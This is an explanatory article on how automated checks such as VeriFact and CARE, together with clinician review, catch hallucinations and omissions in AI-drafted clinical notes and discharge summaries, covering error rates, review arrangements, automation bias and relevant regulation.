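# Clinician review in hybrid AI verification: when to call in a human expert, and how reviewers use supporting evidence

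## How automated checks and clinicians share the work of verification

In a hybrid verification system, software checks text that an AI system has written, and a human expert then judges some or all of the results. In medicine, the text is a clinical document and the expert is a clinician. The software compares each statement with a source, usually the patient's electronic health record (EHR) and sometimes the medical literature.

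Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent clinical prose that is mostly right. Their errors are hard to spot because they are just as fluent, and checking by hand is slow. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLMs that grade medical text, cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3-mini scored a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes. This is why people want software to do part of the checking, though they disagree about which part.

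### Where the text comes from

The most familiar source is the ambient scribe, a program that records the conversation between doctor and patient and uses it to draft the visit note. Scribes have spread quickly. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (2026) describes a large academic health system that offered the technology to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. By the end of March, 20.1% of the system's visit notes included scribed text. At the end of August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 different scribes were in use in England's National Health Service (NHS).

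LLMs also draft discharge summaries, which tell the next doctor what happened during a hospital stay, and replies to patients' online portal messages. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, 30% used AI for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes; 28% for billing codes, charts or visit notes; 28% for chart summaries; and 19% for replies to patients (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). Two years earlier, 12% used it for chart summaries and 9% for replies to patients, according to the AMA's *Physician AI sentiment report*. These figures are shares of physicians who report any use, so they are a poor guide to how many documents LLMs have drafted.

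### Hallucinations and omissions

A hallucination is output that the source does not support, and an omission is important source content that the output leaves out. Patients have noticed both kinds of error, and Healthwatch England, which speaks for patients in the English health system, has gathered examples. In one case, described in Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk*, an MRI result read "null demyelination", meaning that the scan showed no sign of a type of nerve damage linked to multiple sclerosis. The AI tool recorded that demyelination was present. Other tools confused similar drug names or left out the instructions for repeat prescriptions.

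The most detailed hand count of errors in LLM-written notes comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, by Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025). Most of them worked for Tortus, a company that sells a scribe. They had an LLM write 450 notes from transcripts of 25 primary care consultations, using 18 different set-ups, and recruited 50 doctors to compare the notes and transcripts sentence by sentence. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) were hallucinations. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 1,712 (3.45%) held relevant content that the notes left out. The averages per note are easier to compare because the percentages have different denominators. Each note had about 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones. The doctors classed 84 hallucinations and 286 omissions as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or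 treatment, so major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations.

Results for individual setups varied a good deal from the averages. One rewording of the prompt cut major hallucinations from four to one across 25 notes, while adding a step to extract facts before writing the note raised them from four to 25. Notes written by clinicians also contain mistakes, with an average of at least one error and four omissions per note, according to earlier research that Asgari and colleagues cite.

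AI-written discharge summaries also leave out key facts more often than they contradict them. For *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), senior physicians at Stanford picked three facts per patient that a summary must not leave out, for 30 patients. Summaries by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, contained 48% of those facts when the model received all the notes in one prompt, and 65% when a workflow took it through the notes one at a time. Across the models tested, summaries contradicted between 10% and 25% of the key facts, always a smaller share than they left out.

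AI scribes already on the market make many kinds of errors. *One note in three* (2026) took a census of three such products, labelled Scribe A, B and C, and sorted 618 findings into 17 subcategories, though it counted some errors more than once.

The difference between hallucinations and omissions matters for designing checks, because software can test a statement that is in the text but has nothing to test when one is left out.

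### One check, step by step

An automated check is software that labels a statement as supported, contradicted or not addressed by a source. A well-documented example is VeriFact, which Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built at Stanford to compare text about a patient with that patient's own electronic health record (EHR). The version described here ran on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in July 2024.

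VeriFact first splits the text into claims, each small enough for a reader to judge true or false on its own. An ordinary sentence often makes several assertions, some true and some false, so no single label fits it. The LLM takes a passage of up to about 100 words and rewrites it as simple sentences, each with one subject, one predicate and one object. The splitting can go wrong. From a sentence that listed four tests and three negative findings, the LLM derived the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eye, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

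VeriFact next retrieves evidence for each claim from the patient's earlier notes. It splits these notes in the same way and stores the resulting facts in a database, each with its date and note type. For every claim, it searches the database by meaning and, in the better configurations, by shared words as well. A second model then ranks the results and passes the best ones to the last stage. Chung and colleagues tried passing on 5, 10, 25 and 50 facts. More facts brought the labels closer to those of clinicians, and this setting mattered more than any other they varied. This is because the last stage works only from the retrieved facts, so a decisive entry that the search misses cannot affect the label.

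That last stage is an LLM judge, a large language model that grades or labels text, often another model's output. It receives one claim and the retrieved facts, and it returns a label with a short written reason. "Supported" means that the record backs the whole claim. "Not Supported" means that the record contradicts the claim or backs only part of it. "Not Addressed" means that the record does not mention the matter. Such a claim may be a hallucination, or it may be something true that the clinician learned at the bedside and nobody had yet written down.

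Chung and colleagues illustrate this with a summary that Llama 3.1 wrote about a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. According to the summary, he needed a breathing tube and drugs to maintain his blood pressure because of worsening septic shock. The splitting step turned part of that sentence into the claim "The patient was intubated due to worsening septic shock." The search returned several nursing note entries. Two gave upcoming procedures as the reason for the tube, and another recorded that staff removed it shortly after he returned to intensive care. The judge labelled the claim Not Supported.

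This error is instructive because nearly everything in it is true. The man had septic shock and a breathing tube, and only the "due to" linking them is wrong. A clinician reading the summary by itself would have little reason to question that link, and the next doctor would conclude that sepsis had put him on a ventilator.

A reviewer first sees a score sheet: 27 of the 30 claims Supported (90%), two Not Supported and one Not Addressed, with a paragraph of reasons for each group. Below it come the individual claims. Four of the thirty, in shortened form, look like this:

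| Claim in the summary | What the search found in the EHR | Label |
|---|---|---|
| He had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | Physician's note: history of COPD. Nursing note: shortness of breath | Supported |
| Doctors intubated him because of worsening septic shock | Nursing notes: intubated for the procedures, tube out soon after his return to intensive care | Not Supported |
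| He had a history of cardiomyopathy | Extensive heart trouble, but no mention of cardiomyopathy | Not Supported |
| He arrived with vomiting | No mention | Not Addressed |

The middle column contains snippets, which are short source passages shown beside a claim because they support or contradict it. The last three rows have flags, which are marks that send an item to a reviewer or draw the reviewer's attention to it. The label on the cardiomyopathy claim is debatable because the retrieved facts never mention the condition, so Not Addressed seems to fit better. Chung and colleagues found that VeriFact tended to choose Not Supported where clinicians chose Not Addressed. Reviewers can resolve this by reading the snippet, but if they see only the label, they may look for a contradiction that doesn't exist.

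VeriFact tests only what the text contains, so it cannot detect omissions. It also treats the EHR as the truth, although records contain misdiagnoses and outdated passages copied forward from earlier notes. An old error can stay in the database even after a clinician has corrected it in a newer note.

The same design works with other sources. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits an LLM's answer to a medical question into facts and tests each one against retrieved reference text. It rewrites the facts that fail, for up to three rounds, without needing a clinician to step in.

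Chung and colleagues needed human labels to evaluate VeriFact, and the effort this took shows why people want software to do the job. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 statements, with three clinicians labelling each one. (*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the data release that matches the final publication. This release has 13,070 statements and adds judges from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families.) Each label took nearly two and a half minutes on average. At that pace, one clinician would need over an hour to check the thirty claims in the bile duct summary. A doctor who knew the patient would be faster, but probably not fast enough to do this for every document. VeriFact's labels matched the clinicians' consensus on roughly nine in ten statements from LLM-written summaries, but this figure measures overall agreement,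 not the share of errors VeriFact found.

### Where a clinician can enter

A clinician can enter this process at four points, and a hospital can combine them.

The earliest point for verification is before anyone releases a draft. Grolleau and colleagues plan a pilot in which the clinician names a few critical facts about the patient, and a panel of LLM judges then checks whether the draft includes or contradicts them. The panel can catch omissions this way, but only of facts the clinician named. Chung and colleagues propose that a program could use VeriFact's scores to reject or revise a draft before a clinician sees it.

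Clinicians usually review AI output at sign-off, when they read the finished draft, correct it and approve it for the record. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, reissued in July 2026, tells organisations to make sure that users review and approve a scribe's output before it is used further. Rhode Island also requires a review of the note, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. California's rule on messages instead requires a disclaimer on AI messages that no clinician has read, which implies that some will be sent unread.

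A clinician can also become involved when an automated check flags an item. The flags may show a clinician who is already reading the whole document where to look closely. If clinicians see only the flagged items, the arrangement is called review by exception.

The last point is a later audit, in which clinicians review a sample of documents already in the record. NHS England asks for ongoing audits of this kind. An audit comes too late to keep an error out of the record, but clinicians can use it to learn how many errors the software misses, which requires reading statements that the software did not flag.

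### Counting the errors that escape

A short formula makes it possible to compare these arrangements. Suppose that a batch of documents contains N statements and that a share e of them is wrong, so that there are N × e errors. The check flags a share r of the errors. This share is its recall. Reviewers then correct some of the errors in front of them, and the share they correct is their catch rate. It needs two values, cf for flagged errors and cu for unflagged ones, because people read differently when a flag has warned them. The errors that remain are the flagged ones that reviewers fail to correct plus the unflagged ones that they fail to correct:

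Errors that escape = N × e × [r(1 − cf) + (1 − r)(1 − cu)]

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the formula behaves. Of 1,000 statements, 50 are wrong. A check with a recall of 0.88 flags 44 of these errors and misses six. Reviewers correct 80% of the flagged errors. If they also read the unflagged text, they correct 30% of the errors there. A clinician who reads everything without the check corrects half of all errors.

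| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Flagged errors that escape | Unflagged errors that escape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician reads everything, no check | none flagged | 25 of 50 | 25 |
| Clinician reads only the flags | 8.8 of 44 | 6 of 6 | 14.8 |
| Clinician reads everything, with flags | 8.8 of 44 | 4.2 of 6 | 13.0 |

On these figures, reading everything with flags catches 1.8 more errors than review by exception, but it requires the clinician to read more than 900 further statements if most of the flags are correct. The extra reading seems hard to justify at this recall, but the case for it is stronger when recall is lower. If r falls to 0.6, review by exception misses 26 errors, one more than a clinician working without software, while reading everything with flags misses 20. With the other values unchanged, review by exception and unaided reading miss the same number of errors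 at a recall of 0.625.

The most doubtful value is cu, which may be lower than the unaided reader's 0.5. Using 0.5 would bring the last row of the table down to 11.8. But a clinician who knows that software has already checked the text may read the unflagged parts less closely. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the lack of a flag, without enough checking. The errors that software misses may also be the ones that people find hardest. If cu is zero, reading the whole text catches no more errors than reading only the flagged parts, and takes far longer.

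The error rate, e, is uncertain too. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, notes published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. In the invented example, review by exception would let through about four errors at the lower rate and 182 at the higher. Because e multiplies the whole expression, changing it does not affect which arrangement lets fewer errors through, as long as the other quantities stay the same.

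The formula leaves out some things that matter to a hospital. It counts a wrong drug dose and a wrong date as one error each. It excludes omissions, which are not among the N statements. It also has no term for false alarms. The lower a check's precision, the share of its flags that are real errors, the more time reviewers spend on correct statements. A check that flags more readily usually has higher recall but lower precision.

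Those who want a clinician to read every output rely on a high cu, because they expect an attentive professional to find a useful share of the errors the software missed. Advocates of review by exception rely instead on a high r. If recall is high enough, few errors remain in the unread text, and clinicians can focus on the flagged items, where cf should be high.

Snippets are worth attaching if they raise cf, the share of flagged errors the clinician catches. In the invented example, raising cf from 0.8 to 0.9 catches 4.4 more errors, more than twice as many as reading all the unflagged text would. If snippets made reviewers too ready to dismiss flags and cf fell to 0.6, review by exception would let through 23.6 errors, almost as many as the clinician working alone. Proposals to have the clinician name the key facts before software judges the draft are made mainly in the hope of catching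 omissions, which the formula does not cover.

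## Should a clinician read every output? The case for and the case against

The usual rule for AI-drafted clinical text is that a clinician reads the whole draft and signs it. Defenders of the rule argue that clinicians catch enough errors, though not all, to justify the time, and that somebody has to answer for the document anyway. Critics reply that a signature shows little more than that a clinician opened the draft. The dispute is partly about cu, the share of unflagged errors that a reader corrects, and partly about the purpose of a signature.

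### Why a clinician should read everything

Clinicians know things that aren't in the record. When VeriFact labels a claim Not Addressed, the doctor who was in the room can usually tell whether it is a hallucination. HealthDay (2026) reported an example from Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente in California. He said that how manic patients speak matters more than what they say, and that the Abridge scribe Kaiser uses struggles to pick this up, so he and his colleagues end up correcting its notes. Software that compared such a note with a transcript would probably miss the problem, because the transcript doesn't record tone of voice either.

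A reader who knows the patient may also notice what is missing. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* gathered 147 sets of written feedback from ten physicians on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the feedback was positive. When the physicians found a summary inaccurate, they complained of missing or confusing information more often than of hallucinations. One hallucination described a narrowed heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate", which could have changed the patient's treatment. An automated check has a fair chance of catching that error because the right word is in the record, but it cannot detect missing information. The paper holds the physician responsible for verifying the summary, at least in the technology's current state.

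Another argument for reading every output is that clinicians should be accountable for what they sign. On this view, an unread document is worse than a read one even when both contain the same errors. The next doctor will stop a drug or skip a test because a colleague has vouched for the discharge summary, and people can vouch only for what they have read. The clinician who signs the summary can lose their licence, and a patient or a court can ask them why a sentence is there. They cannot answer if they have not read it.

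This argument is weakest where it infers that whoever is responsible for a document must read it. Many hospital laboratories already let software release routine blood results that fall within set limits, and the laboratory's director is responsible for those results without having seen them. Defenders of full review can reply that a blood analyser's error rate is known, whereas a hospital rarely knows the error rate of an LLM it has just bought.

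### What the Stanford pilot measured

A physician read every draft that went into the record during a trial of MedAgentBrief in daily use. MedAgentBrief is the Stanford workflow that builds a discharge summary by going through a patient's notes one at a time. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the trial ran for ten weeks from August 1, 2025, on a 24-bed unit, and the results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. The workflow used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025.

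Each night MedAgentBrief drafted a summary of every patient's stay and sent it by secure email to the unit's 11 hospitalists, doctors who specialise in hospital inpatients. Grolleau and colleagues explain that the workflow tags each new statement with the note it came from. *Anonymized sample of a MedAgentBrief-generated summary* has a "Show Citations" switch for tracing statements back to their sources. The physicians could ignore the drafts. The system produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and physicians used the AI text, with edits, in 219 of the final summaries (57%).

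The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They also rated the harm that each draft could do if it went out unedited. According to the team's conference abstract, *MedAgentBrief*, they saw no potential for harm in 88 drafts. They saw a possibility of mild harm in 11, though they thought it unlikely in nine of them, and rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm.

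That draft noted that the patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course and was taking the oral drug to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A doctor reading it later could have concluded that the original infection still needed treatment. Independent reviewers decided that the draft posed no risk, but it illustrates the case for full review because the statement about the switch was accurate and a physician noticed that the explanation was missing.

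The trial measured physicians' ratings, not catch rates. Calculating a catch rate requires knowing all the errors in the drafts, but the feedback lists only those that physicians noticed. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the journal paper's statement that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review". This must be true of the omissions physicians reported, but it gives no information about any they didn't report.

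Earlier work by the same group suggests that the rest could be numerous. With GPT-4o, this workflow left out 35% of the facts that senior physicians had listed in advance. The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the better models in those tests, so that figure doesn't carry over. But a physician can find omissions more easily with a list of facts to check than without one.

The sample may also make the drafts look better than they were. Physicians gave feedback on 88 of the 219 drafts they used (40%) but only 12 of the 165 they did not use (7%). If physicians left some drafts unused because of poor quality, the worst drafts are underrepresented. According to the abstract, the study was also small, took place at a single site and involved patients who were less ill than average hospital inpatients.

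The physicians thought the tool saved them far more time than it did. More than 65% believed that it saved them time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, TechTarget reports. The record system's logs had data from before the trial for seven physicians. Five of them cut their median time per summary by up to 2.9 minutes, and the other two spent up to 1.5 minutes more. Overall, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Because the drafts arrived by email, the logs may not include time that physicians spent reading them there. Burnout scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although they rose for two of the ten physicians who answered. The researchers attribute the fall to revising a draft feeling easier than writing from nothing. Stanford kept the tool in use for another six months and switched it off in April 2026, before a similar product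 arrived from its record system's supplier.

April Liang, a hospitalist and co-author of the paper, said the drafts helped most with complicated patients she met shortly before they went home. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which the primary care team needed to know about. This benefit complicates the argument that relies on the clinician's knowledge. Hospital doctors work in shifts, and the person who signs the summary may have known the patient for a day. That doctor learns about the stay mainly from the draft and the record, and has to go back to the notes to notice an omission.

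### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They are also expected to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

These duties are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A scribe that only drafts text may fall into neither group. The Act also doesn't cover clinicians who paste notes into a consumer chatbot on their own initiative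 (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 2026). Data protection law, professional standards and hospital policy cover that practice instead.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Decision support software is excluded if it meets four criteria in a 2016 statute, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the last criterion is that the software's purpose must include enabling the professional "to independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them. The National Law Review notes that, under the 2026 guidance, the FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges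 whether such a review is possible.

A product can pass this test even if no clinician ever does the review, because the software only has to be intended to make that review possible. The test also applies to software that makes recommendations, and a scribe may make none. Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the hospital system MedStar Health, told HealthDay that there is currently no federal safeguard to vet scribe software.

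California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when health providers use generative AI to produce messages to patients about their clinical care. Each message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. The exemption gives clinics a reason to have a professional read the messages, but the law sets no standard for how careful the review must be.

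Federal transparency rules have loosened. Starting in 2025, makers of certified record systems had to supply "model cards", which describe how developers designed, trained and tested an AI tool. In December 2025, the federal health IT office, ONC, proposed ending this requirement as part of a plan to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on October 28, 2026 and takes effect on December 28. It removes only 14 criteria, but it also ends the model card requirement and a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Developers may still have to provide such information under customer contracts, FDA requirements or nondiscrimination law, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health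 IT Certification*.

The American Hospital Association had opposed the change because it considered the information critical to patient safety. Regulators answered that few clinicians opened the model cards. Both may be right, because a model card can help a hospital decide whether to buy a tool, but a doctor cannot use it at sign-off to check whether a particular sentence about a patient is true. Hospitals that want the information will now have to ask for it in their contracts.

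None of these rules sets a share of errors that the reviewing clinician must catch.

### Why a signature may not protect the patient

Critics of sign-off cite automation bias, which can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion even when they have contrary evidence. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments, many from aviation. They found the effect in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. A related effect, complacency, appears mainly when people have several tasks competing for their attention, as hospital doctors do when they finish notes between patients.

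This behaviour may not be laziness, since attention is limited and a doctor who has read fifty good drafts in a row has some reason to direct it elsewhere. But the next draft will read just as smoothly even if it is wrong.

Attention also declines over time. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Later vigilance research has found similar declines in many monitoring tasks, though editing a note is more active than watching a dial and may hold attention better.

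Errors are harder to find when they are rare, even in a short session. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and become more willing to answer "nothing there".

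Errors in AI-written notes are rare in this sense. The count by Asgari and colleagues works out at about one hallucination for every 68 sentences a doctor would read. If software with a recall of 0.88 checks the notes first, the unflagged text contains about one hallucination in every 20 notes. So r and cu are probably linked. As the check gets better, the errors it misses become rarer, and a clinician reading the rest is likely to find a smaller share of them. The size of this effect in clinical text is unknown, since searching for objects in pictures is only a rough model of reading.

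In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on public bodies' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone. Others stress that officials may overrule the software, or require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that they all rely on people to judge the quality of an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably.

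His second objection is that such policies make matters worse, because promising human oversight reassures the public and makes flawed tools easier to adopt. When a tool does harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake. Green would put the burden on the institution instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then review the case.

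Green was writing about tools such as the risk scores that judges see before deciding on bail. His first objection applies less strongly to clinical drafts, because a doctor can look up whether a patient received a drug, while a judge cannot look up whether a defendant will reoffend. His second objection applies more easily. A hospital that buys an AI scribe and tells clinicians to review every note shifts responsibility for errors to them, whether or not it gives them time to find any.

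### How much clinicians say they check

Surveys of AI use in medicine mostly cover whether clinicians use the tools and what they think of them. Stoiacovici and colleagues also asked what clinicians do with the output. Between January and March 2026, they surveyed staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week, mostly for referral letters and discharge summaries. Nine in ten of these 56 used ChatGPT, in whatever version was then available.

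The regular users said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line before adding them to the record, and 64% had come across at least one error that could have affected a patient's care. Only about one in five staff knew of any hospital guidance on these tools.

Incomplete checking lowers cu in the formula for escaping errors. If a clinician checks 70% of drafts line by line, correcting 30% of the unflagged errors in those drafts and none in the others, her overall cu is 0.21. The true figure would be somewhat higher, since people may catch a few errors while skimming.

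Users who trusted the tools more checked less, although the correlation was modest (−0.31). Users who had encountered a serious error checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% among those who had not. A serious error may make people more careful, but the causation could run the other way, because people who check more will find more errors. Stoiacovici and colleagues also suggest a possible benign explanation for the 70%, that experienced users check risky passages closely and skim safe ones.

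These are small numbers from one hospital, and people tend to overstate how conscientious they are, so the true figure may be lower than 70%. The users had also chosen the tools themselves, mostly without official approval. Doctors whose employer has installed a scribe may check less because they assume somebody has tested it, or more if the employer insists. Training is scarce elsewhere too. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 1,005 British general practitioners in which one in four used generative AI, and 95% of those users had received no professional training in it.

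### How each side answers the other

Defenders of full review can accept most of the psychological evidence and still want clinicians to read every output. If tired, hurried readers miss errors, a hospital can give them more time or shorter drafts, whereas removing the readers guarantees that unflagged errors stay in. Defenders can also point out that Green's alternative requires clinicians to read unflagged text, because nobody can show that a form of oversight works without knowing what it misses.

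The critics' best reply is that thorough checking could use up the time a draft saves. Liang estimates that writing a discharge summary from scratch takes her 15 to 30 minutes. At the pace of the clinicians who labelled claims for VeriFact, checking thirty claims would take over an hour. A patient's own doctor would be faster, but a draft still saves time only if the doctor leaves much of it unchecked. Employers may then fill whatever time is saved with more work. Boyer told HealthDay he feared that managers would schedule more patients because they expected AI to save time, leaving him less time to correct the notes. Kaiser Permanente responded that it does not require clinicians to use AI.

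Critics also doubt that reading a draft is a good way to find omissions. Stoiacovici and colleagues observe that a fluent summary gives no sign that anything is missing, and they recommend checking the draft against the source record instead of reading it for plausibility. Someone writing a summary has to ask what mattered during the stay, while someone editing one may ask only whether each sentence looks right. Defenders can cite the antibiotics case, where a physician did notice the missing explanation, but one case cannot show how often that happens.

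The most useful measurement would therefore be the share of omissions that clinicians catch when they read drafts at their normal pace. Asgari and colleagues counted 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions in 450 notes. Suppose that a check flags 88% of the hallucinations and that a clinician who reads the unflagged text corrects 30% of the rest. She would then catch one major hallucination in about every 150 notes. If she also noticed just 10% of the major omissions, she would catch one in about every 16 notes. These percentages are invented, but omissions would make up most of the errors she caught under a wide range of values. Reading everything is easy to defend if clinicians notice a fair share of omissions, but reading the unflagged text adds very little safety if they notice almost none.

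Several experiments have counted the errors that clinicians catch and miss, and hospitals can do the same with audits or planted errors. It is harder to test clinicians on patients they have treated themselves, but the argument for full review depends on what they know about those patients. If the catch rate were low, the accountability argument would still hold, but the signing doctor could not credibly answer for every sentence, so someone at the hospital would have to answer for choosing the software and monitoring its errors.

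## The case for sending clinicians only what the checks flag

If clinicians miss many errors when they read whole drafts, one response is review by exception, which shows them only what the software flags. Supporters think that expert time is the scarcest resource in the process and does the most good where errors are likely. They still have to explain how a hospital can know which errors the software failed to flag. Some recent work addresses this by having the hospital set a limit on missed errors in advance.

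### Too much text for the experts available

In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) argue that physician review of every output is too expensive and slow to scale. Physicians are in short supply and many are burned out, so they have little capacity for more checking. The number of checks could also grow faster than the number of documents, because when AI agents do a job in many steps, each section, note and action may need its own check. No hospital could assign a doctor to each one.

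The records are also long. In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) describe a system built at Duke University that predicts diagnoses from a patient's whole record. To predict attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), they used outpatient records up to the age of three, which averaged about 108,000 tokens, or roughly 80,000 words. They conclude that clinicians cannot practically audit every generated claim against a record of that size. For the same reason, they evaluated their own system with text matching and an LLM judge instead of clinicians.

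Review by exception saves the most time when it spares clinicians a search through the patient's record, and much less when it only spares them some sentences of the draft. A hospital summary may have fewer than twenty sentences, which a doctor can read in a couple of minutes. Finding out whether those sentences are true, and what they leave out, takes longer.

### Flagging, withholding and deferring

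Software can limit what reaches an expert in several ways, and they leave the expert with different work.

Flagging keeps the draft and leaves the clinician to check and correct the marked sentences.

Withholding, which researchers call abstention, means rejecting the whole draft when the software's confidence in it is too low. One doubtful sentence can be enough to reject a draft with thirty good ones. The clinician then has to read the whole draft or write the document from scratch.

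Deferral means that software makes some decisions itself, such as whether a scan shows cancer, and leaves the others to a person. Researchers have studied it mostly in medical imaging. It fits drafted text less well, because a summary contains many separate claims and the software may have high confidence in most of them.

### How CARE sets a threshold

Each of these methods needs a cut-off for how doubtful a sentence must look before a clinician sees it. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to set the cut-off from data. CARE, developed at Stanford and Google DeepMind, is software that adds flags to a finished summary without changing the model that wrote it.

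The method starts with a calibration set, a sample of documents with an answer key. In the main experiments, Llama 3.3 70B, an open Meta model from December 2024, wrote the summaries. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, then produced the answer key by labelling every summary sentence as supported by the source or not.

Labelling with GPT-5 is too expensive for daily use, so a cheaper LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, scores the sentences. It answers the same question five times for each sentence, choosing "supported" (1 point), "partial" (0.5) or "unsupported" (0) each time. CARE averages the five scores, so four "supported" answers and one "partial" give 0.9. Repeating the question helps because an LLM's answers can vary between runs, although GPT-5-mini gave the same answer all five times for 84% to 90% of sentences.

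CARE flags a sentence when its score is at or below a threshold. Raising the threshold adds flags, so it can only reduce the number of hallucinations that escape. For each possible threshold, CARE counts the calibration documents that would still contain at least one unflagged hallucination. It then picks the lowest threshold, which means the fewest flags, that satisfies this rule:

(n / (n + 1)) × R + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α

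Here n is the number of calibration documents, R is the share of them with at least one unflagged hallucination, and α is the share the hospital will tolerate. The procedure is called conformal risk control.

Bedi and colleagues used α = 0.15 and, for most of their datasets, 350 calibration documents. If k of those documents contain an unflagged hallucination, R is k/350 and the rule simplifies to (k + 1)/351 ≤ 0.15. The left side is 14.8% when k = 51 and 15.1% when k = 52, so at most 51 of the 350 documents may contain an unflagged hallucination.

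A plain 15% of 350 would have allowed 52. The rule is slightly stricter because it also counts the next document to arrive and assumes that its summary contains an unflagged hallucination. If the new document comes from the same mix as the calibration documents, its summary is no more likely than any of theirs to contain one. The chance that a new summary contains an unflagged hallucination is then at most α, averaged over many calibration sets and new documents. The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of documents changes, as the team's stress tests confirm.

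Guessing the threshold works less well than calibrating it. On ACI-Bench, a set of doctor-patient conversations, a majority vote of the judge's five answers left an unflagged hallucination in 18.3% of test documents. CARE's calibrated threshold reduced that to 12.2%, while the share of sentences flagged rose only from 11.7% to 13.7%. Bedi and colleagues also tried a default cut-off of 0.5 on seven combinations of detector and dataset, and in five of them the share of documents with an unflagged hallucination exceeded 15%.

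The limit α applies to the share of documents that contain an unflagged hallucination, whereas recall is the share of hallucinated sentences that are flagged. On chest X-ray reports, CARE flagged only 82.9% of the hallucinated sentences, but just 5.7% of the documents contained an unflagged one, because many reports had no hallucinations. On long hospital admissions, it flagged 94.9% of the hallucinated sentences, but 12.8% of the documents still contained at least one unflagged hallucination.

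### Why omissions need two thresholds

CARE also looks for omissions, which VeriFact and similar checks cannot detect. The judge scores each source sentence for importance and for non-coverage, which is high when the summary appears to leave the sentence out. CARE "surfaces" a sentence, or shows it to the clinician, only if both scores reach their thresholds.

CARE uses an importance test to leave out sentences such as greetings, which are missing from the summary but don't matter. It also uses a coverage test to leave out important sentences that the summary already contains, which probably include the diagnosis. Without the coverage test, CARE would have to surface 57.3% of the conversation on ACI-Bench instead of 29.3%.

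Setting the importance threshold first and adding the coverage test afterwards breaks the guarantee, though it would be simpler. Suppose an importance threshold alone misses 15% of the real omissions, the most the hospital allows. Adding a coverage test can only remove sentences from the surfaced list, and some of those will be real omissions. When Bedi and colleagues tried this, the average share of omissions missed per document rose to between 18.8% and 49.8%, over the limit on all five datasets.

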